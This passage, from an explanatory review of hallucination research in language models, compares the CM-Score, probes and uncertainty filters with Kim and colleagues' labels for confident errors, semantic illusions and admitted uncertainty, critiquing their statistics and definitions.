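It also suggests a method that Simhi and colleagues didn't test. A developer could ask each question under several prompts and withhold the answer if the replies disagree. Repeated samples from one prompt agree when the model is confidently wrong under that prompt, but a second prompt may bring out the right answer. A fair test would have to use prompts that weren't used to select the questions, and count the right answers the method withheld.

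### How much the probes' advantage means

The ordinary probe's small drop is the most informative result in the comparison because it suggests that the activations contain signs of an error that the output probabilities don't show. If the probe only picked up how certain the model was, it should have missed CM cases as the filters did.

But the comparison favoured the probes. They were trained on half of the data, which included labelled errors from the same model, question collection and kinds of prompt as the test. The filters need labels only to set a cut-off, and the mitigation prompts need none. Some of the probes' advantage may come from learning patterns specific to this data, such as which topics the model tends to get wrong or which have flawed reference answers.

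Researchers could compare the probe and the filters more fairly by training a second logistic regression on the same labelled answers, with the certainty scores as its only input. If this regression did much worse than the probe on CM cases, the probe's advantage would have to come from the activations. Researchers could also train the probe on TriviaQA and test it on Natural Questions, where patterns specific to TriviaQA would help it less.

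The low end of the tuned probe's 1% to 5% gain could be due to chance. With the child's prompt on Natural Questions, the six models together made 9,838 HK+ errors, which leaves about 4,900 for testing. If all three measures flag 15% of those, the strict set has about 740 cases. If the two probes classify a fifth of these differently, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 3 percentage points. A gain of 5 points would then be fairly secure, but a gain of 1 point could easily be chance. More prompts add cases, but many of those cases come from the same questions.

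The gain may be small because the probe already fits the cases being repeated. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 4,096 activations at each layer, so a probe has 4,096 weights to adjust. A probe trained on fewer answers than that can usually fit every label exactly, and repeating a case it already fits changes the weights little. If so, more varied CM cases might help more than extra copies.

Even a perfect probe would only partly solve the problem, because it withholds the answer to a question the model has shown it can answer. When the probe gives a warning, a developer could instead ask the question again with another prompt or look the answer up. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which people who use a commercial model through a website or API normally don't have.

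### Newer models and other methods

The six models are open-weight models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The mitigation results don't include the larger Gemma-2-27B. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports how often larger models make errors despite knowing the answer, but it doesn't show whether filters, prompts and probes would rank in the same order for those models.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes the probabilities and activations at the start of the answer. By then the model may have settled on an answer, so it could give the first token a very high probability whether the answer is right or wrong. The filters might therefore do worse than in *HACK*, and a probe would need new training data.

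The answers in the experiments are at most ten tokens long. A longer reply may contain a dozen claims, only one of which is a confident error, and withholding the whole reply would lose the other eleven. Researchers would have to split such a reply into claims and measure certainty for each one before calculating a CM-Score.

The main limitation Simhi and colleagues give is that they induced the hallucinations they studied, so errors in ordinary use may have other triggers. This matters especially for the probes, which were trained and tested on the same kind of induced errors. The researchers suggest repeating the work with real users' prompts.

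There appear to be no published CM-Scores for models released in 2026, or for methods that change a model by further training, such as rewarding it for saying "I don't know". Unlike a filter, which can only remove answers, further training may cause confident errors on questions the original model answered correctly. The score would miss these errors because it counts only the original model's CM cases. A training method could therefore remove all of those cases, create just as many new ones and still score 1. Researchers would need to repeat the whole search for CM cases on the trained model and report the number of cases before and after training.

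## Separating confident errors from admitted uncertainty

The CM-Score leaves out questions the model never answered correctly, and it measures certainty from probabilities, which most readers never see. Kim and colleagues sort wrong answers by what the model writes when asked the same question in many forms. Their labels cover questions the model can't answer and separate plain wrong answers from admissions of doubt.

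### Three labels for a wrong answer

If a model answers the original prompt correctly, the question gets no error label. If it doesn't, the researchers ask again under a set of test conditions that combine rewordings of the question, different instructions and different sampling settings. No condition may add a hint. With r(c) as the response under condition c, and the original prompt included among the conditions, the labels are

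semantic illusion: r(c) is correct for at least one c

expressed uncertainty: r(c) is never correct, and admits doubt for at least one c

confabulation: r(c) is never correct and never admits doubt

Admitting uncertainty means hedging, as in "I am not sure but maybe", or declining to answer. Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty.

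Each label applies to a question and a model together, not to a single response. The table uses invented responses to show how this would work for the Greenland question.

| Original prompt | Other conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Arctic fox" | "Polar bear" once, otherwise "Arctic fox" | Semantic illusion |
| "Arctic fox" | Always a wrong animal | Confabulation |
| "Arctic fox" | "I don't know" once, otherwise a wrong animal | Expressed uncertainty |
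| "I don't know" | "Polar bear" once, otherwise "I don't know" | Semantic illusion |

The last two rows don't fit well with the idea that a hallucination is a confident error. In the third row, the model's answer to the original prompt was false and unhedged, yet the question counts as expressed uncertainty. The question in the fourth row counts as a hallucination even though the model admitted uncertainty when given the original prompt.

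Kim and colleagues take the word "confabulation" from medicine, where it describes false accounts that patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Many of those answers would count as semantic illusions here, because some of the samples are right.

### How many rewordings are enough

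Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI and checked that each paraphrase kept the question's meaning. They combined these with three instructions to give only a short answer and five decoding settings (greedy generation and four kinds of sampling), for a total of 450 combinations per question. A second version of the test adds a fourth instruction, which ends "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

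About ten paraphrases are enough for fairly stable labels. Kim and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to compare the labels from smaller sets of paraphrases with those from all 30. Kappa reached about 0.8 at ten paraphrases. If the labels are distributed as in the first version of the test, roughly nine questions in ten keep the same label. Some of this agreement arises because the ten paraphrases are among the 30.

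The labels also stay mostly the same when the sampling settings change. Under one of the more random settings, Llama gave identically worded answers only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature generation, which most research groups have the resources to run.

Testing more paraphrases can lower the confabulation rate but never raise it, because one correct answer is enough to reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, and later wrong answers don't reverse that. The measured rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of errors for which no rewording would produce the right answer.

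This bound applies to what Kim and colleagues call accessible knowledge, meaning that at least one condition produces the right answer. It isn't a bound on ignorance in the ordinary sense, because a model can guess correctly. If a model doesn't know an answer but has a 2% chance of guessing it on each independent attempt, it will be right at least once in 10 attempts about 18% of the time, and at least once in 30 about 45% of the time. One correct guess is enough to move the question out of the confabulation group.

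To rule out paraphrases that give the answer away, Kim and colleagues compared how likely the model found the reference answer A after a paraphrase V and after the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases of questions that the model sometimes got right were not noticeably more helpful. This is good evidence that hints in the paraphrases don't explain the correct answers, but it doesn't address whether the model got them right by luck.

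Many semantic illusions are also weak evidence that the model knows the answer. In the typical case, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. By comparison, Simhi and colleagues treat an answer as known only if the model gets it right six times out of six.

### What researchers count as a hallucination

Kim and colleagues also examined how other researchers define "hallucination". They collected 91 papers about text from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with the word in the title. Of these, 32 (35%) define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 36 as any factual error, 19 as text that is unfaithful to a source document, and 4 as text that contradicts itself.

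Papers that define hallucination as confident error don't always measure it that way. Of the 32 papers in the published list that use this definition, 10 treat all wrong outputs alike and 7 use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination. The other 15 acknowledge that hallucination and uncertainty are different, though some of them don't act on the difference.

A survey of 24 first authors found a similar gap between principle and practice. Of the 24, 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. The respondents answered before they learned what Kim and colleagues expected to find, so they were less likely to give the answer the researchers wanted. But the sample is small, and people who care about the definition may have been more likely to reply.

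In the survey, "uncertainty" covered both doubt expressed in words and uncertainty estimated from a model's outputs or internal state, so the result is broader than it first appears. A researcher could agree that "I don't know" is not a hallucination and still accept using token probabilities to find hallucinations, because deciding what counts as an error is separate from deciding how to detect one.

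The audit also found that about 15% of the papers conclude that fixing the errors requires, at least in part, outside knowledge or retraining. Most of those (11% of all the papers) never tested whether the errors would disappear under another wording. Rewording might be enough to fix semantic illusions, and Kim and colleagues recommend trying it before adding a search system.

### Fourteen methods under the new labels

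Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Some compare repeated samples, some read the model's internal activity, and three add outside knowledge, for example by editing correct facts into the model's parameters. The team tested the methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. To keep the tests faithful, they asked the researchers who developed the methods to run them.

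The models were prompted for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Models from several families gave high scores to wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer, so the scores added little information beyond the wording of the responses.

The table gives average results under both versions of the test for the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty. The hallucination score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers the method rates as more suspect. The last column gives the share of flagged errors that the methods replaced with a correct answer.

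| | Share of errors | Hallucination score | Errors missed | Flagged errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusions, short answers only | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| Confabulations, short answers only | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty, short answers only | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Semantic illusions, "I don't know" allowed | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Confabulations, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% | 2.2% |
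| Expressed uncertainty, "I don't know" allowed | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% | 0.4% |

Allowing "I don't know" cut confabulations, the errors that no rewording could fix, from 36% of errors to 4%. The model would therefore abstain on most of these questions when allowed to. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess partly because nothing rewards them for abstaining, though here adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to reduce guessing, without any change in training.

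However, the detectors scored only the answer to the original prompt, so the fourth instruction changed the labels but not the answers being scored. Consistent with this, weighting each miss rate by its share of errors gives an overall miss rate of about 35% under both versions.

This undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that hallucination detectors mostly respond to admitted uncertainty. Kim and colleagues count a high score for expressed uncertainty as a detector failure, since in their scheme it isn't a hallucination. But when "I don't know" was allowed, at least 30 of the 32 percentage points of expressed uncertainty came from questions whose answers had counted as confabulations without that option. The model had answered those questions wrongly under the original prompt, with no sign of doubt, so the detectors were right to flag such answers.

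A more useful conclusion from the same figures is that the detectors seem to pick up uncertainty that the original answers didn't express. Confabulations that lost their label when the model was allowed to say "I don't know" had an average score of about 0.55, compared with 0.42 for those that kept it. The detectors therefore rated answers as more suspect when the model would have withdrawn them if allowed to express doubt.

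The seven detection methods miss an average of 50.4% of the errors that the model stands by, a higher rate than for any other errors. These errors are the study's closest match to certainty misalignment, but they differ in that no wording produced the right answer. The miss rate varies widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

As with certainty misalignment, faulty reference answers could explain part of this miss rate, because a model will stand by a correct answer even if the reference marks it wrong. The remaining confabulations make up 4 of every 100 errors, so if one in 100 recorded errors was a correct answer that the model stood by, such answers would make up a quarter of the group. Checking the group by hand would show how much of the 50.4% miss rate reflects actual errors.

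Confabulations are also a small part of what the detectors miss. Among 1,000 errors made when "I don't know" is an allowed answer, the detectors miss about 20 confabulations, 99 cases of expressed uncertainty and 230 semantic illusions. A developer who wanted to catch more errors of any kind would do better to start with semantic illusions, which are also easier to correct.

None of these results shows how often the detectors flag correct answers. A method that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero and a CM-Score of 1.

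### Which methods correct which errors

The difference in correction is much larger than the difference in detection. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. They corrected roughly a fifth of all semantic illusions, flagged or not.

Methods that add outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20% of them. We should expect them to do better if the model lacks the fact, but 20% is low for methods meant to supply it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the methods often add information other than the missing fact. These methods also flag all three kinds of error at similar rates, so they spend effort adding outside knowledge for errors that a rewording might have fixed.

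Performance also depended on the source of the uncertainty signal. Methods that use the wording of a response were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which by definition contain no doubtful wording. Methods that compare the meanings of repeated samples corrected more semantic illusions than the others. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use the model's internal activity were best at detecting confabulations. They detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, regardless of the number of paraphrases.

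That last result fits with *HACK*, where the probes held up better on certainty misalignment than the filters did. However, the groups in this study are small and overlap. Two methods use wording, four use internal activity, and one of these uses both, so a single unusual method could have changed the ranking.

### Whether the labels decide the result

An obvious objection is that the main result is circular. A confabulation is defined as an error that no rewording of the prompt corrects, so any method that works by changing the prompt will fail on it by definition.

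Kim and colleagues reply that they used the paraphrases only to assign labels. The methods received the original prompt but not the paraphrases, the other instructions or the labels. The gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything, including those that alter how the model generates text or read its internal activity. They conclude that the labels predict which remedies will work and don't merely restate the definition.

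The reply shows that no information leaked from the labels to the methods. But selection can produce a gap even without a leak, as it could in the steering experiment in *HACK*. Another attempt has already produced the right answer for every semantic illusion, while dozens of attempts have failed for every confabulation.

We can estimate how much selection contributes. If the typical semantic illusion is correct under 13% to 17% of paraphrases, then asking again with a random paraphrase should correct roughly that share, compared with none of the confabulations. The methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged. On this rough estimate, about half of their success is no more than a second attempt would achieve. (The 13% to 17% are medians for all semantic illusions, and the average for flagged ones may differ.)

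A better experiment would use half of the paraphrases to assign the labels and one of the others as a baseline. If a published method did no better than this second attempt at the question, its success on semantic illusions would be weak evidence for the method.

The number of paraphrases used for labeling also changes which errors the methods have to detect. With "I don't know" allowed, methods that test several wordings detected about 76% of semantic illusions when the labels came from few paraphrases, but only 67% when they came from many. More likely than not, the larger set adds questions the model rarely gets right, which are harder to detect. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that it filters out the easy cases, but more paraphrases never remove a question from the group, since the right answer stays on record.

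### How the labels fit with the CM-Score

The findings from the two lines of research seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues find that errors are easier to fix when the model can answer the question, while Simhi and colleagues find that existing methods do badly on some of these errors. The table shows how each scheme would classify the same errors. Its first two rows assume that the plain prompt from the knowledge test is one of the conditions used to assign the labels.

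| Error | Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right six times out of six under the plain prompt, now wrong with high certainty | Certainty misalignment | Semantic illusion |
| Right six times out of six, now wrong with low certainty | Hesitation | Semantic illusion |
| Right one to five times out of six | Dropped | Semantic illusion |
| Never right in six attempts, but right under a rewording | Lack of knowledge (HK−) | Semantic illusion |
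| Never right under any wording, no doubt admitted | Lack of knowledge (HK−) | Confabulation |
| Never right under any wording, doubt admitted at least once | Lack of knowledge (HK−) | Expressed uncertainty |

Certainty misalignment is a small part of a much larger group of errors. Semantic illusions make up over 60% of the errors in the study by Kim and colleagues. In *HACK*, hallucinations despite knowledge (HK+) make up only about a tenth of the errors on TriviaQA, and the model is not certain in most of those. The two studies use different questions and prompts, so the shares aren't strictly comparable, but many more errors clearly meet Kim and colleagues' looser test of knowledge.

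An average over all errors can easily hide a poor result on a small subset of them. Suppose a model makes 100 semantic illusions, 80 with low certainty and 20 with high certainty, and a method corrects 29 of the 80 and 1 of the 20. The method corrects 30% of the illusions overall, about the same as the uncertainty-based methods did, but only 5% of the high-certainty ones.

This would also explain why comparing samples looks useful in one study and weak in the other. Samples disagree on most semantic illusions, so a method can choose the right answer from among them, but samples rarely disagree on high-certainty errors.

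The studies also define success differently. Kim and colleagues count an error as mitigated only if the method replaces it with a correct answer, whereas the CM-Score also counts a withheld answer. This greatly affects how hard confabulations appear to mitigate. With only short answers allowed, a system that withheld every answer flagged by the uncertainty-based detectors would remove about 66% of confabulations and 64% of semantic illusions, which eliminates the gap between 4% and 30%. Part of the gap returns when "I don't know" is allowed, because the system would then remove about 50% of confabulations and 64% of semantic illusions.

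A developer therefore needs to decide what to do with flagged answers before deciding which errors are hard to handle. A medical service that sends doubtful questions to a doctor can treat both kinds of error in much the same way. A search assistant that has to answer can't, because correcting a confabulation usually requires a fact from outside the model.

The CM-Score excludes errors from lack of knowledge, so it does not count confabulations. But the confabulations that models still produce when invited to say "I don't know" are the errors that the detectors miss most often and the correction methods almost never fix. A system could therefore produce all of these errors and still have an excellent CM-Score.

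The labels record whether the model admits doubt in words, but not how much probability it puts on its answer. Neither paper sorts errors by knowledge, measured certainty and stated doubt together, although one set of experiments could record all three. Those experiments would show whether high-certainty semantic illusions are as hard to correct as the CM-Score suggests, and whether they are easier to correct than high-certainty confabulations.

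Both schemes also need a reference answer, so a developer can use them to test a system but not to sort its errors while people are using it. If a live system gives different answers to two wordings of a question, the model may have learned the right one or may be guessing each time.

Evidence from everyday use is less exact. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on matters such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, an unhedged error that gives a reader no reason to check. Full Fact's "transparency" criterion covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, but also how it uses sources and whether it separates fact from opinion, so a score on that criterion isn't a rate of confident errors.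 The charity also found a handful of clear cases in which chatbots answered inconsistently. A wrong answer that becomes right the next day resembles a semantic illusion, though a chatbot that searches the web may have found a better page.
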